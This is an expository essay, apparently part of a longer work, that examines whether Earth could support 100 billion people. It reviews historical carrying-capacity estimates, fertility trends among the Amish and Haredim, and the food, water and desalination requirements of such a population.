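Antoni van Leeuwenhoek, the Dutch pioneer of the microscope, made the first known estimate in 1679. He estimated that Holland had about a million people and that the world's inhabitable land was about 13,400 times as large as Holland. If all of it were as crowded as Holland, the Earth would hold 13.4 billion people, more than 20 times the number then alive.

Later writers used other methods to estimate how many people Earth could hold. According to Sayre's *Genesis, History, and Limits of Carrying Capacity*, William Godwin used the population density of China in 1820 to arrive at nine billion. In 1925 the geographer Albrecht Penck assigned a density to each of eleven climatic regions and arrived at 7.7 billion. Others fitted curves to past growth, as Raymond Pearl did, or divided the potential harvest by what one person eats. More recent computer models combine several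 limits. The South African newspaper Daily Maverick describes one that covers seven regions and puts the world's capacity at 18 billion in its baseline and 5.8 billion in its worst scenario.

In *Reconsidering the Limits to World Population* (2004), van den Bergh and Rietveld combined the results of 69 earlier studies, which contained 94 separate population limits with a median of 7.7 billion people. Given the technology of the time, they put the lower bound at 0.65 billion and the upper bound at 98 billion. Some secondary accounts give the upper bound as 9.8 billion, but Cohen (2024) quotes the original sentence in *Can Earth support 4 billion people sustainably and well?*, and the figure there is 98 billion. A world of 100 billion would be just above that bound.

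The median summarizes opinions that have not converged. Cohen (2017), in *How many people can the Earth support?*, counts at least 90 estimates since Leeuwenhoek's, from under a billion to more than a billion billion billion. The estimates show no upward or downward trend, and their scatter has grown, whereas measurements of a constant of nature, such as the speed of light, draw closer together as methods improve.

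In *What Is the Earth's Carrying Capacity?*, Pueyo (2024) finds it suspicious that the most common estimate is about 8 billion, almost exactly the number of people now alive. He concludes that most analysts lack imagination, and that they see today's problems and decide the world must be full. But the coincidence is weaker than it looks, because the world had 6.4 billion people when van den Bergh and Rietveld published their median, and fewer than 6 billion when the last of the 65 estimates in Cohen's best-known collection appeared. Half of those 65 estimates lie between 4 and 16 billion. The typical analyst therefore expected room for more people, but far fewer than 100 billion.

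### What separates low estimates from high ones

Much of the variation in estimates of how many people Earth could support comes from the standard of living they assume. In 1912 the economist Karl Ballod estimated that Earth could support 2.3 billion people at an American standard of living, 5.6 billion at a German one and more than 22 billion at a Japanese one.

Technology matters as much. Goff (2025), in *Theoretical Limits to Growth*, describes a low estimate by Lianos and Pseiridis (2016), who fitted a formula to past ecological footprints. They found that a 1% fall in population could offset a 1.88% rise in income per person. At the then-average income of about $11,000, the footprint would fit within one Earth only if the population were no more than 3.1 billion. Goff objects that the formula leaves no room for technology to reduce the damage done by each dollar of income. Holding technology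 constant makes a low estimate almost certain.

Estimates based on plant growth can give very different population limits. According to Cohen, the world's plants produce about 225 billion tonnes of organic matter a year beyond what they use themselves. That contains enough calories for a trillion people, if people could digest wood and no other creature ate anything. But in 1986 four scientists, including Paul and Anne Ehrlich, estimated that 5 billion people were already using or displacing 31% of plant growth on land. If each person's share stayed the same, land plants could support only 5 ÷ 0.31, or about 16 billion people.

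Heilig (1993), in *How Many People Can Be Fed on Earth?*, sorts such limits into five levels. The highest is the biophysical maximum, roughly the trillion above. Technical, environmental, economic and social limits each lower that number in turn. No estimate above 100 billion accounts for more than the first few of these limits.

### De Wit's calculation from sunlight

The Dutch agronomist Cornelis de Wit asked how much food sunlight could produce, regardless of existing harvests. *Photosynthesis of Crop Surfaces* (De Wit, 1966) begins with a single leaf that has all the water and nutrients it needs. Its photosynthesis rises with the light at first but hardly increases once the light is strong. A crop of large, flat leaves therefore wastes much of the sunlight, making about 30 kilograms of carbohydrate per hectare per hour when the sun is halfway up the sky. Real crops can reach about 60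 kilograms because their small leaves, set at many angles, spread the light more evenly.

De Wit then accounted for the height of the sun and the cloud cover at each latitude in each month. In the Netherlands, a full crop canopy could make about 375 kilograms per hectare per day in June but only 40 in December.

In 1967 he applied the method to the whole world. He divided the land into bands of 10 degrees of latitude, estimated the potential yield of each and assumed that a person eats 2,740 kilocalories a day. He calculated that this land could feed 1,022 billion people.

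Goff writes that de Wit assumed a quarter of incoming solar energy could become food, but no crop comes close to that. The quarter must refer to the carbohydrate that plants make. In *Plant Production* (1968), de Wit puts the world's average potential at 78,000 kilograms of carbohydrate per hectare per year. At about 4,000 kilocalories per kilogram, this reproduces the result:

78,000 × 4,000 × ¼ = 78 million kilocalories per hectare

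78 million ÷ 1 million per person per year = 78 people per hectare

78 × 13 billion hectares ≈ 1,000 billion people

Thirteen billion hectares is nearly all the land outside Antarctica, including the Sahara and the Himalayas. In 1968, De Wit considered only 18% of the land, or 2.4 billion hectares, suitable for farming, and he lowered the number of people per hectare to 50. If farmers reached potential yields on a quarter of that land, they could supply the calories for 30 billion people and leave the other three-quarters for protein and raw materials. At the same yields, supplying the calories for 100 billion people would take 2 billion hectares, or five-sixths of the farmable land.

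Those yields averaged 15,700 kilograms of food per hectare, while India's rice fields produced less than 1,000 at the time. De Wit told a questioner that he had calculated how large yields could be, not recommended a policy. He said the food problem was mainly social and economic.

### A recalculation with real crops

Franck, von Bloh and colleagues (2011), in *Harvesting the sun*, replaced de Wit's idealised canopy with a computer model of the world's vegetation. It divides the land into cells of half a degree of latitude and longitude and calculates the yields of the most productive crops in each. As a starting point, they ran it with the crops where farmers grew them in 2005 and found enough calories for 11.4 billion people. They then changed how people use the land:

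- If people farmed all of it, it could feed 282 billion.
- If they spared the rainforests and the northern evergreen forests, it could feed 150 billion.
- If they grew only pasture for animals, it could feed 96 billion.

None of these figures leaves any land for towns or recreation. Both de Wit and Franck and colleagues therefore repeated their calculations with an allowance for land that people use for other purposes. If each person needs *a* square metres of farmland and *u* square metres for everything else, a land area *A* supports:

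population = A ÷ (a + u)

| Other land per person | De Wit, billions | Franck and colleagues, billions | Franck and colleagues' land with unlimited yields, billions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,022 | 282 | no limit |
| 750 m² | 146 | 89 | about 133 |
| 1,500 m² | 79 | 54 | about 67 |

The last column follows from the formula. Franck and colleagues' results are consistent with a land area of about 100 million square kilometres and about 355 square metres of farmland per person. If yields rose without limit, *a* would shrink towards zero, but *u* would remain. With *u* at 1,500 square metres, 100 billion people would not fit even if their food took up no land.

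Franck and colleagues warn that in such extreme scenarios humankind "may only vegetate on this planet." Goff notes that they also left out limits on fresh water, nutrients, energy, crop protection and the transport of food. Binder and colleagues (2020), whose model Goff summarises, later estimated that Earth could support at least 200 billion people with technology that already works somewhere, and tens of trillions with ideal technology. Their model includes people and plants but no other species, and does not account for quality of life.

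### Cohen's criticism

De Wit's answer falls from a trillion people to 79 billion when each person is allowed 1,500 square metres of land for other uses. The size of that allowance is a choice, not a fact about nature. In the densest part of Hong Kong, people live at about 40,000 per square kilometre, or 25 square metres each.

Cohen considers this the basic fault of the whole literature. Natural constraints are real, but which of them applies depends on what people choose to eat, how much inequality they accept, what risks they run and how far ahead they look. He lists 11 such questions. One, which no measurement could settle, is whether the population should stay at a billion if that is all the Earth can support during an ice age, or grow to 8 billion in warm periods and shrink again afterwards. Cohen adds that some estimates are more political than scientific. High ones are meant to show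 that growth is no problem, and low ones that the world is overpopulated. He thinks the idea of a human carrying capacity has "questionable scientific content" and would rather ask what to do for people over the next 25 years.

His criticism applies to Bradshaw and colleagues' estimate of 2.5 billion as much as to Franck and colleagues' estimate of 282 billion. But an estimate with stated conditions can still rule out some scenarios, as the table does for 100 billion people with 1,500 square metres each.

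### Could 100 billion people live like the Dutch?

Pueyo makes the most direct recent case for 100 billion. He starts, like Leeuwenhoek, with the Netherlands, which has about 545 people per square kilometre and is among the happiest countries. At that density, the world's habitable and barren land would hold about 70 billion people. Pueyo says that a density "a bit" higher than the Netherlands' would bring the total to 100 billion.

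If 100 billion people were spread over the world's roughly 130 million square kilometres of ice-free land, there would be 770 per square kilometre, about 40% more than in the Netherlands today. Each person would have 1,300 square metres, compared with about 1,800 in the Netherlands, and that share would include farms, forests, mountains and desert. Such densities are possible, since Bangladesh has more than 1,000 people per square kilometre. But the Dutch buy animal feed, timber, metals and fuel from less crowded countries, and if the whole world were as crowded as the Netherlands, there would be nowhere else to buy them.

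Pueyo also says that if everyone lived as closely together as people in the city of Hong Kong, 100 billion would fit into Algeria, leaving 98% of the land to nature. The arithmetic is right, but it uses the density of the inner city. Hong Kong as a whole, with its hills and outlying islands, had about 5,400 people per square kilometre in the early 1990s. At that density, 100 billion people would fill about 18 million square kilometres, slightly more than the area of Russia.

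That would still leave well over four-fifths of the ice-free land, so living space is not the main obstacle. The argument depends on whether the remaining land and the sea can supply everything else. For this, Pueyo relies on desalinated seawater, intensive farming and nuclear power.

Pueyo acknowledges that there could be millions of other limiting factors and asks how anyone could prove that none of them matters. He responds by addressing the strongest critics, a group of scientists who define nine "planetary boundaries" for processes such as climate change and the clearing of forests. In 2023 they judged that humanity had crossed six. Pueyo accepts that people have cut down too many forests and put too much carbon dioxide into the air, but he regards these as problems to solve on the way to 100 billion. London's air, for example, was filthy in the 19th century and is now much cleaner.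 This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks that crossing a boundary is always irreversible, but it cannot rule out a shortage that the critics have missed, and under the law of the minimum a single shortage would be enough to limit the population.

### Simon's argument and Bartlett's reply

Pueyo's confidence is based on an argument the economist Julian Simon made in *The Ultimate Resource* (1981). When a growing population makes a material scarce, its price rises, so people can profit by finding a new deposit, a way to use less or a substitute. Some succeed, and the material or its substitute often ends up cheaper than the material was before the shortage. For instance, glass fibre replaced copper in telephone cables. A larger population causes more shortages but also has more inventors, so Simon saw human ingenuity as the one resource that all the others depend on.

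In 1980 Simon bet Paul Ehrlich that the inflation-adjusted prices of five metals would be lower ten years later. All five fell, even though the world's population grew by more than 800 million, and Ehrlich paid. Simon was also lucky in his dates. Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010) reran the bet for every ten-year period from 1900 to 2008 and found that Ehrlich would have won most of them.

Lithium is a recent example in Simon's favour. Its price soared until late 2022 as battery makers bought more, then fell steeply as new supplies became available. Pueyo goes further and claims that humans have never run out of a single resource, which is not quite true. In 1987, miners in Greenland exhausted the world's only large deposit of cryolite, a mineral used to make aluminium. But manufacturers had already learned to make it artificially, as Simon would have predicted.

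The mechanism works less well where people don't pay for what they use up. A farmer who pumps from a shared aquifer pays for the electricity but not for the water that neighbours lose, so the price barely reflects scarcity. Cohen adds that an extra worker is a great asset on an empty frontier, where land and water are plentiful, but contributes less once these run short. A country that cannot grow enough food can trade computer chips for it, but the world as a whole has no one to trade with.

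The physicist Albert Bartlett criticized the time span in Simon's argument. In 1995 Simon wrote that people already had the technology to feed, clothe and supply energy to an ever-growing population for the next seven billion years. He later said he had meant seven million. Bartlett calculated that after seven million years of 1% annual growth, the population, then 5.7 billion, would reach a number with more than 30,000 digits. At that rate, today's population would outnumber the atoms in the observable universe in about 16,000 years.

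Like Coale's argument, Bartlett's reply rules out endless growth but not growth that stops at 100 billion. Simon's argument gives a reason to expect people to raise some limits, but it doesn't show that they can raise every limit twelvefold.

### Whether the world would ever get there

Pueyo does not expect the world to reach 100 billion people. He thinks the United Nations' projected peak of about 10 billion is probably too high. To show how much time technology would have, he imagines a "crazy scenario" in which women have 2.5 children on average. He says each 30-year generation would then be 25% larger than the last, and the population would take 300 years to reach 100 billion.

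The 25% comes from dividing 2.5 by 2, as if two children were enough to replace their parents. With a replacement level of 2.1, each generation is only 19% larger:

ln(12.05) ÷ ln(2.5 ÷ 2.1) ≈ 14.3 generations, or about 430 years

At Pueyo's own figure of 25%, reaching 100 billion would take about 335 years, but population momentum and longer lives could shorten that time. Basten and colleagues' scenario for the same fertility reaches 77 billion people in 2300, and would pass 100 billion around 2340 if growth continued at the rate that this fertility implies. Pueyo's 300 years is therefore possible, though not for the reason he gives. Either way, the world would reach 100 billion only after the 23rd century.

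Even if the Earth could support 100 billion people, its population might never get that high. Although shortages could stop growth, having enough resources does not make people have children. Canada has fewer than five people per square kilometre and exports large amounts of food, yet its women have only about 1.25 children on average.

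## Whether fertility will stay low for two centuries

Reaching 100 billion people by 2300 would take about 2.7 to 2.9 children per woman, but most demographers expect fertility to stay below replacement. Some evolutionary researchers disagree. They argue that people from large families tend to have more children, so the traits that lead to large families should spread until growth resumes.

### Why large families might spread

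Suppose half the women in a village have one child and half have three. The average is two children per woman, but three-quarters of the children grow up in the larger families, so children come from families with an average of 2.5 children. If daughters had exactly as many children as their mothers, fertility would rise from 2 to 2.5 in one generation. If daughters resembled their mothers only slightly, it would rise less.

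Collins and Page (2018), in *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely*, built this effect into the UN's projection method. They needed a figure for heritability, the share of the variation in a trait that comes from genetic differences. Studies of twins and families in low-fertility countries mostly put it between 0.2 and 0.4 for the number of children, and Collins and Page chose 0.3. Their equation is:

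rise in fertility per generation = h² × (θ − f)

Here h² is heritability, f is the average number of children per woman, and θ is the size of the family that the average child comes from. In the village, fertility would rise by 0.3 × (2.5 − 2), or 0.15 children.

For real countries, Collins and Page assumed that family sizes follow a Poisson distribution, the pattern that chance produces when everyone has the same underlying birth rate. θ is then always f + 1, so fertility rises by 0.3 children every 30 years, whatever its starting level. The assumption is convenient but hard to reconcile with the theory, because if chance alone caused the differences between families, children could not inherit a tendency toward larger or smaller families.

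Collins and Page applied the equation only to countries that had completed the demographic transition. They projected world fertility of 2.21 children per woman at the end of the century instead of 1.82, and a population of 12.4 billion in 2100 instead of 11.3 billion. In their projection, European fertility rose to 2.46, and the chance that world population would stop growing this century fell below 5%.

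An extra 1.1 billion people would still leave the world far from 100 billion, but the equation puts no limit on the rise. If world fertility kept increasing by one child per century after 2100, the population would pass 100 billion in the 2260s, when women would have about 3.8 children on average.

Fertility in the United States fell from slightly over 2 children per woman in 2007 to around 1.66, according to *Amish fertility in the United States* (Stone, Anderson and Thiehoff, 2025), while the equation implies a rise of almost 0.2 over the same period. In *American Fertility Still Runs in Families*, the economist Bryan Caplan finds that Americans with more siblings have more children. But four years of decline at the pace since 2000 more than cancel the effect of one extra sibling.

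Collins and Page acknowledge that their simulation leaves out new lifestyles and other changes that could lower fertility again. They think a recovery is still possible because some people have kept having large families despite contraception, paid work for women and low child mortality. A new influence would have to be of a different kind to reduce these people's fertility.

This reply assumes that inherited traits will keep their effect on fertility, but the heritability of fertility has changed greatly over time. *Cross-National Patterns of Intergenerational Continuities in Childbearing in Developed Countries* describes a study of 10,931 pairs of English mothers and daughters between the mid-16th and mid-19th centuries, which found a correlation of only 0.02 between their numbers of children. Among Danish twins, heritability was close to zero before the demographic transition and reached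 0.4 to 0.5 during it. Before contraception, a couple's wish for children made little difference to how many they had. The traits that matter today could also lose their influence.

Some of the evidence may also overstate how fast people from large families are becoming a larger share of the population. Among Danes born in 1968–69, the 8.8% with four or more siblings had 15.1% of the cohort's births by the end of 1994. But these Danes were then no older than 26. Those from large families may have started having children earlier, and the gap could narrow as people from smaller families have theirs.

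### When high-fertility groups fail to grow

Even if children do take after their parents, a group with large families can shrink. In *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth*, Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues (2022) divide a population into people who have large families and people who have small ones. Some children of large families switch to small ones. If nobody switches the other way, the high-fertility group grows only if:

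p × F > 1

F is the number of daughters per woman in the group, and p is the share of those daughters who also have large families. A group with 1.2 daughters per woman is above replacement, but if only 80% of those daughters have large families, p × F is 0.96 and the group shrinks by 4% each generation.

Arenberg and colleagues also give an example in which daughters switch between small and large families in both directions. Women in the low-fertility group have 0.33 daughters on average, and a quarter of these daughters switch to large families. The whole population still shrinks, although fertility clearly runs in families. But the long-run decline is only about 1.3% per generation, and the population would grow if the share of daughters from large families who keep to large families rose from 80% to 82%. Inherited fertility therefore does not guarantee growth, which depends on the actual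 values of p and F.

Arenberg and colleagues think that F will fall. They compared women born between the 1950s and the 1980s in 48 mostly developing countries, which together have 60% of the world's births. The number of children women had by age 30 declined in 46 of the countries. In India, it declined in all 16 groups defined by region, religion, schooling and urban or rural residence. American women born in the 1970s had about 20% fewer children over their lifetimes than those born in the 1940s, among both the religious and the non-religious. Retention is also imperfect, as the share of Americans who call themselves religious fell from 57% in 1988 to 43% in 2019.

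In *Composition Beats Collapse*, Galiani and Sosa (2025) reach the opposite conclusion using a model of how parents pass on their culture, fitted to US and world data. They found that groups with high fertility whose children tend to stay in the group eventually make the total population grow, even if every country is below replacement. In the model, Muslims are the largest religious group after ten generations. But fertility in Iran and Turkey, where most people are Muslim, is already below 1.5 children per woman. A world religion is too varied to have one lasting level of fertility, so small, strict communities are a better test.

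### The Amish and Haredi Jews

The Amish are a Christian group in North America who limit their use of modern technology. Haredi, or ultra-Orthodox, Jews follow religious law strictly and live mainly in Israel and the United States. Both groups average about six children per woman in countries with modern medicine, and most of those children stay in the group.

| | Amish in North America | Haredim in Israel |
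|---|---|---|
| Population | 421,200 | 1.31 million |
| Growth per year | 3.2% since 2017 | 3.45% |
| Children per woman | 6.1 | 6.2 |
| Share of young people who stay | about 85% | 86.5% |

The Amish population and growth figures come from Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026*, and the fertility and retention figures come from Cory Anderson, a demographer at Penn State. The Haredi figures come from Regev and Miletzky (2026), in *State of Haredi Society Annual Report 2025*. Both groups easily pass the test set by Arenberg and colleagues. A woman with six children has about three daughters on average, and if 85% of them stay in the group, each generation is about 2.5 times as large as the last.

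If the Amish population kept growing by 3.3% a year from 400,000, it would reach 2.9 billion by 2300, or 3.4 billion with continuous compounding. If the Haredi population kept growing by 4% a year from two million, it would pass 100 billion around 2302.

The growth rate matters more than the starting population. If the Amish kept growing at 3.2% a year, their average since 2017, they would number 2.1 billion in 2300. At 2.5%, their growth in the latest year, they would number 360 million, about a sixth as many. A single year's estimate is weak evidence of a slowdown, since Elizabethtown College compiles its totals from directories, newsletters and local informants.

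Staetsky (2024), in *A “Demographic Hybrid”*, estimates that there were 2.3 million Haredim worldwide in 2023 and that their number was growing by 3.5 to 4% a year, which suggests at least 2.4 million now. Cahaner and Malach (2025), in *Annual Statistical Report on Ultra-Orthodox (Haredi) Society in Israel 2025*, put growth in Israel at 4.2%. At that rate, 2.4 million people would become 189 billion by 2300. Regev and Miletzky put growth in Israel at 3.85% before counting people who leave or join the community, and 3.45% afterwards. At 3.45%, the population would be 26 billion in 2300 and would reach 100 billion only around 2340. Staetsky projects no further than 2040, on the grounds that large changes in growth are unlikely within a single generation, but a calculation to 2300 covers more than nine generations.

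The next table shows how many Haredim there would be in 2300 if fertility and retention changed today and stayed constant afterward. It starts from 2.4 million people and uses the long-run growth formula, with a replacement level of 2.05 children per woman and an average maternal age of 29. Population momentum would raise the lower figures somewhat.

| Children per woman | Everyone stays | 86.5% stay | 70% stay |
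|---|---|---|---|
| 6.2 | 83 billion | 21 billion | 2.9 billion |
| 5 | 11 billion | 2.8 billion | 380 million |
| 4 | 1.3 billion | 340 million | 46 million |
| 3 | 88 million | 22 million | 3 million |

A drop of one or two children per woman would matter more than any uncertainty about today's numbers, and Haredi fertility has already changed by that much within living memory. Regev and Miletzky find that it rose from 4.8 children per woman in 1955 to 7.3 in 2003, then fell to 6.2 by 2020, where it remained in 2023. Cahaner and Malach find a similar fall, from 7.5 to 6.5. Fertility fell most steeply among Sephardi Haredim, whose families come from North Africa and the Middle East, dropping from 6.9 to 5.3 in 20 years. Hasidic women still have 7 children on average.

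The earlier rise in Haredi fertility came as full-time religious study became common among married men. Regev and Miletzky link the later decline partly to cuts in child allowances, rising housing costs and women's more demanding jobs. An official projection had put the Haredim at 32% of Israel's population in 2065, but they expect about 23% if fertility stays at 6.2 children per woman and 18% if it averages 5.

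Haredim may be able to grow only so far without changing, because they rely on outside support. According to Cahaner and Malach, 54% of Haredi men have jobs, compared with 87% of other Jewish men, and Haredi households pay about a third as much as others in income tax, social security and health insurance. A minority can live this way while the rest of the country pays more of the taxes. If Haredim made up most of the world's people, they would have to pay for their own hospitals, roads and allowances, and more men would have to work. That need not reduce their fertility, but it would change the conditions in which their fertility has stayed high.

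The Amish receive less outside support, and their fertility has been steadier. Stone and colleagues compared US survey data with 71 Amish directories and found at most a very modest decline since 2000. The evidence of decline is clearer over a longer period. In a large Ohio settlement, fertility fell by about 1.7 births per woman between 1924 and 2014 (Greksa, 2021, *Population Growth and Fertility Patterns in an Old Order Amish Settlement*). The settlement still grew by 3.0% a year between 1993 and 2014.

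Even a decline this slow would make a big difference by 2300. If Amish fertility fell by 1.7 births every 90 years from now on and 85% of children stayed Amish, growth would end in about 200 years. By the formula, there would be around 15 million Amish by then, not counting some further growth from population momentum.

Differences among the Amish complicate this calculation. *Amish Population Pyramids*, by Colyer, Stein and colleagues, finds that the New Order Amish in one Ohio settlement have the age structure of a population that has stopped growing, while the stricter groups are growing fast. Stone and colleagues find signs of birth control in less strict groups but none among Amish who live on farms without telephones. If the strictest groups maintain their fertility and their children stay in the group, they will make up a growing share of the Amish, and average fertility could stop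 falling or even rise. This is the selection Collins and Page describe, although here it works mainly through upbringing.

The Hutterites, another strict Christian group in North America, once had even larger families. Women born up to the early 1900s who married averaged about 10 children, according to *Modelling the age pattern of fertility*, and the community refused birth control at least until the second half of the 20th century. Hutterite families have since become much smaller, although they still live in separate farming colonies. Isolation and strict belief can keep fertility high for generations, but they did not keep it high permanently among the Hutterites.

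The Amish and Haredim make permanent decline less certain. A few such groups could eventually return the world's population to growth, perhaps after a long fall. But for the population to reach 100 billion by 2300, at least one of them would have to keep nearly its present fertility and retention while growing from a small minority to most of humanity.

### Whether countries recover from low fertility

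Fertility could also rise if ordinary families became larger again. In *After the Spike* (2025), the economists Dean Spears and Michael Geruso count 26 countries with good records in which the lifetime average number of children per woman has fallen below 1.9 since 1950. It has not returned to replacement level in any of them.

Yearly fertility rates recover more often, partly because they react to changes in timing. If women postpone having children, the rate drops for some years and rises when they have them, even if each woman has as many children as before. The US rate fell to about 1.74 in 1976 and returned to roughly replacement level in 2007, but then dropped well below it.

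Kazakhstan had a much larger recovery. Its fertility rate fell to about 1.8 in 1999, after the Soviet economy collapsed, and rose above 3 around 2020. This shows that fertility can climb well above replacement after falling below it. But Kazakhstan had been below replacement for only a few years, so nearly all its young adults had grown up when larger families were normal. Countries such as Germany and Japan, by contrast, have had low fertility for half a century.

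The baby boom is the best precedent in rich countries for a recovery from low fertility. American fertility fell to just over two children per woman in the 1930s, then rose to about 3.7 in 1957. Swedish fertility was below replacement in the 1930s and above it for most of the next three decades. By the early 1970s, fertility in both countries was below replacement. American fertility had stayed at 2.9 or more for about 20 years, and reaching 100 billion people would require that level everywhere for about ten times as long.

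Israel is a more stable example. Fertility among its non-Haredi Jews was 2.4 children per woman in 1955, dipped to 2.0 around the turn of the century and was 2.3 in 2023, according to Regev and Miletzky. A prosperous, well-educated population can therefore keep fertility above replacement for decades. If the whole world did the same, long-run growth would be about 0.4% a year, enough for some 25 billion people by 2300 before counting population momentum.

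### What birth incentives have achieved

Governments can raise fertility a little by paying parents. Between 1988 and 1997, Quebec paid up to C$8,000 for the birth of a third or later child. In *Subsidizing the Stork* (2005), the economist Kevin Milligan compared Quebec with the rest of Canada and estimated that fertility rose by 12% on average, and by 25% among families eligible for the full amount. A 25% increase would lift a country from 1.6 children per woman to 2.0, but reaching 2.9 would take an increase of about 80%.

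Larger programmes have not clearly produced lasting gains. Hungary introduced tax exemptions for mothers and subsidised loans for families. Its fertility rose from about 1.2 in 2011 to 1.6 in 2021, but had fallen below 1.4 by 2024. Some of the rise may have come from births that couples would have had later anyway.

Coercion has had a stronger effect, but it did not last either. In 1966 Romania banned most abortions, and fertility almost doubled within a year, from 1.9 to 3.7 children per woman. It then gradually fell back towards two by the early 1980s as people found ways round the ban. Thousands of women died after illegal abortions.

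Policy might achieve more than it has in these cases. No country has paid parents anything close to the full cost of a child, including lost earnings, and a government facing rapid population decline might spend far more. But such a government would aim for replacement-level fertility, and would have little reason to keep paying people to have three children once the population had stabilised.

### What much longer lives would change

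With below-replacement fertility, longer lives can raise the population only up to a limit, even if nobody ever dies.

Suppose that women have an average of 1.6 children at today's ages. With 2.05 births for every girl, each generation is 1.6 ÷ 2.05, or 0.78, times as large as the one before. At slightly below the present number of births, about 3.8 billion children will be born in the next 29 years. The following generation will have 3.8 × 0.78 billion, the one after that 3.8 × 0.78² billion, and so on. This is a geometric series, and because 0.78 is less than 1, it has a finite sum:

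3.8 × (1 + 0.78 + 0.78² + …) = 3.8 ÷ (1 − 0.78) ≈ 17 billion

Adding these 17 billion future births to the 8.3 billion people alive today gives about 25 billion. The population would approach that number but never pass it.

More realistic forms of life extension would add far fewer people. In *Demographic Consequences of Defeating Aging* (2010), Leonid Gavrilov and Natalia Gavrilova projected Sweden's population for 100 years using its 2005 birth rates. In their most radical scenario, people stopped ageing at 60, so their risk of death no longer rose with age. The population grew by about a fifth, from 9.1 to 11.0 million.

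Immortality would make it only slightly easier to reach 100 billion people by 2300. If no one died, it would still take about 92 billion births, which requires each generation to be 1.21 times as large as the last. Women would need to have about 2.5 children on average, compared with 2.7 at ordinary lifespans.

Longer lives would have a much larger effect if women could also have children much later. If each woman had 1.6 children at about 29 and another 1.6 some 50 years later, her total of 3.2 would be well above replacement. The population would eventually grow by almost 0.9% a year, close to today's rate. If women had only the original 1.6 children, but later in life, growth would slow because each generation would take longer to arrive.

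## Food, water and nutrients for 100 billion people

Growing enough calories for 100 billion people is less difficult than it seems. If farmers planted all of today's cropland with maize and matched American yields, they could feed about 69 billion people on grain alone. Ordinary diets, water shortages and fertiliser pollution greatly reduce that number, and most ways around these obstacles require large amounts of electricity.

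### Farmland

At 2,500 kilocalories a day each, 100 billion people would eat:

100 billion × 2,500 × 365 ≈ 9.1 × 10¹⁶ kilocalories a year

American farmers harvest about 11 tonnes of maize per hectare, and a kilogram contains about 3,600 kilocalories. A hectare therefore yields about 40 million kilocalories, enough for 43 people:

9.1 × 10¹⁶ ÷ 40 million ≈ 2.3 billion hectares

The world has about 1.6 billion hectares of cropland, so it would need almost 50% more. That would take nearly all the land de Wit considered farmable.

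This calculation assumes that people eat only maize and waste none of it. About 25% of the calories produced are lost between farm and plate, according to *Feeding ten billion people is possible within four terrestrial planetary boundaries* (Gerten, Heck and colleagues, 2020). Animal products increase the harvest needed further, because livestock eat far more calories than they provide. By the Brown University figures that Cohen cites, a diet with a quarter of its calories from animals takes about twice the harvest of a vegetarian one. The table adds losses and animal products to the calculation one at a time.

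| Assumptions | Cropland needed for 100 billion people, billion hectares | People fed from today's cropland, billions |
|---|---|---|
| Only maize, American yields, no losses | 2.3 | 69 |
| Also, a quarter of the food goes to waste | 3.1 | 52 |
| Also, a quarter of calories come from animals | 6.0 | 27 |
| Also, maize yields match the world average of 6 tonnes | 11 | 14 |

The figure in the last row is not far above the 8.3 billion people now alive. Much of the remaining gap exists because most crops yield fewer calories per hectare than maize, and because farmers also grow cotton, coffee and crops for fuel. Eleven billion hectares would be about 85% of all land outside Antarctica.

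American yields would be hard to achieve everywhere, since much of the world's cropland is too dry, too cold or too infertile. Maize also contains too little of two essential amino acids, although 2,500 kilocalories of it a day would provide enough total protein, about 65 grams. Beans would supply these amino acids, but they yield much less per hectare.

Existing farms use far more land than any of these calculations suggest, because animals graze on most of it. Gerten and colleagues count 4.27 billion hectares of cropland and pasture in 2005. Shared equally, the food from that land could have fed 6.7 billion people at their standard of 2,355 kilocalories a day, or one person for about every 6,400 square metres. At that rate, 100 billion people would need about 64 billion hectares, almost five times all the land outside Antarctica.

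Total plant growth is a looser limit. Cohen's figures imply that land plants produce nearly 60% of the world's new organic matter, with enough calories for almost 600 billion people. Food for 100 billion people would be about 17% of the growth on land, but people use or displace much more plant growth than they eat. In 1986 people and their livestock ate about 3% of all plant growth on land and in water, while people used or displaced 19%, partly by clearing land.

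Globaia's *A Living Field Guide* (2026) puts the human share of plant growth at 21%. If each person's share stayed the same, 100 billion people would take about 250% of all plant growth. The limit would be about 40 billion people, compared with the 16 billion implied by the 1986 estimate for land. The two estimates probably differ in what they count as displaced growth. On either estimate, 100 billion people would have to get much more food from each tonne of plants.

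### Water

Crops draw water from the soil and release most of it through their leaves. Growing food for present diets takes about 1,000 cubic metres of water per person a year, most of it rain that falls directly on fields and pastures. At that rate, 100 billion people would need 100,000 cubic kilometres a year. About 110,000 cubic kilometres of rain and snow fall on land each year, so only about a tenth would be left for forests, rivers and cities.

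Gerten and colleagues estimate that farmers used 2,498 cubic kilometres of irrigation water in 2005. At the same rate per person fed, 100 billion people would need about 37,000 cubic kilometres a year, nearly the entire flow of the world's rivers.

With a plant diet and high yields, people would need much less water. A hectare of maize yielding 11 tonnes uses about 6,000 cubic metres of water in a season and feeds 43 people. Each person therefore needs about 140 cubic metres a year, a seventh of what present diets require. A population of 100 billion would need 14,000 cubic kilometres a year, or nearly 19,000 if a quarter of the food is wasted.

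High-yielding crops need less water per tonne because they leave less bare soil for the sun to dry. A field with half the yield therefore needs well over half the water. Gerten and colleagues assume that farmers could prevent half of this evaporation from the soil, for example by covering it with mulch, and store half the rain that now runs off their fields for use in dry spells.

The world gets enough rain for the maize diet, but much of it falls on places such as the Amazon and Congo basins, where using it would mean clearing forest. Farmers in northern India and parts of the Middle East already take more water than their rivers can spare. Globaia's *A Living Planet* (2026) reports that river conditions have moved outside their normal range across 22.6% of the world's land, and soil moisture across 22%.

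Pueyo proposes desalinating seawater, at a cost of about $0.40 a tonne. Modern desalination plants use about 3 kilowatt-hours of electricity per cubic metre (one tonne). Supplying all 100,000 cubic kilometres this way would take 300,000 terawatt-hours a year, compared with the world's total energy use of about 180,000. Even the maize diet would need 42,000 terawatt-hours, more than all the electricity the world now generates. Pumping the water 1,000 metres uphill would roughly double either figure. These are upper bounds, because rain would cover much of the need.

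Pueyo also claims that most crops could be grown profitably with desalinated water today, provided none of it escaped. Maize grown in an open field would lose money, because each tonne of grain takes about 545 cubic metres of water, which would cost about $220, while maize usually sells for around $200 a tonne. Growers would therefore have to keep the water from escaping, which requires a sealed greenhouse that captures the vapour from the leaves. Tomatoes and lettuce sell for enough per tonne to pay for such a greenhouse, but grain does not.

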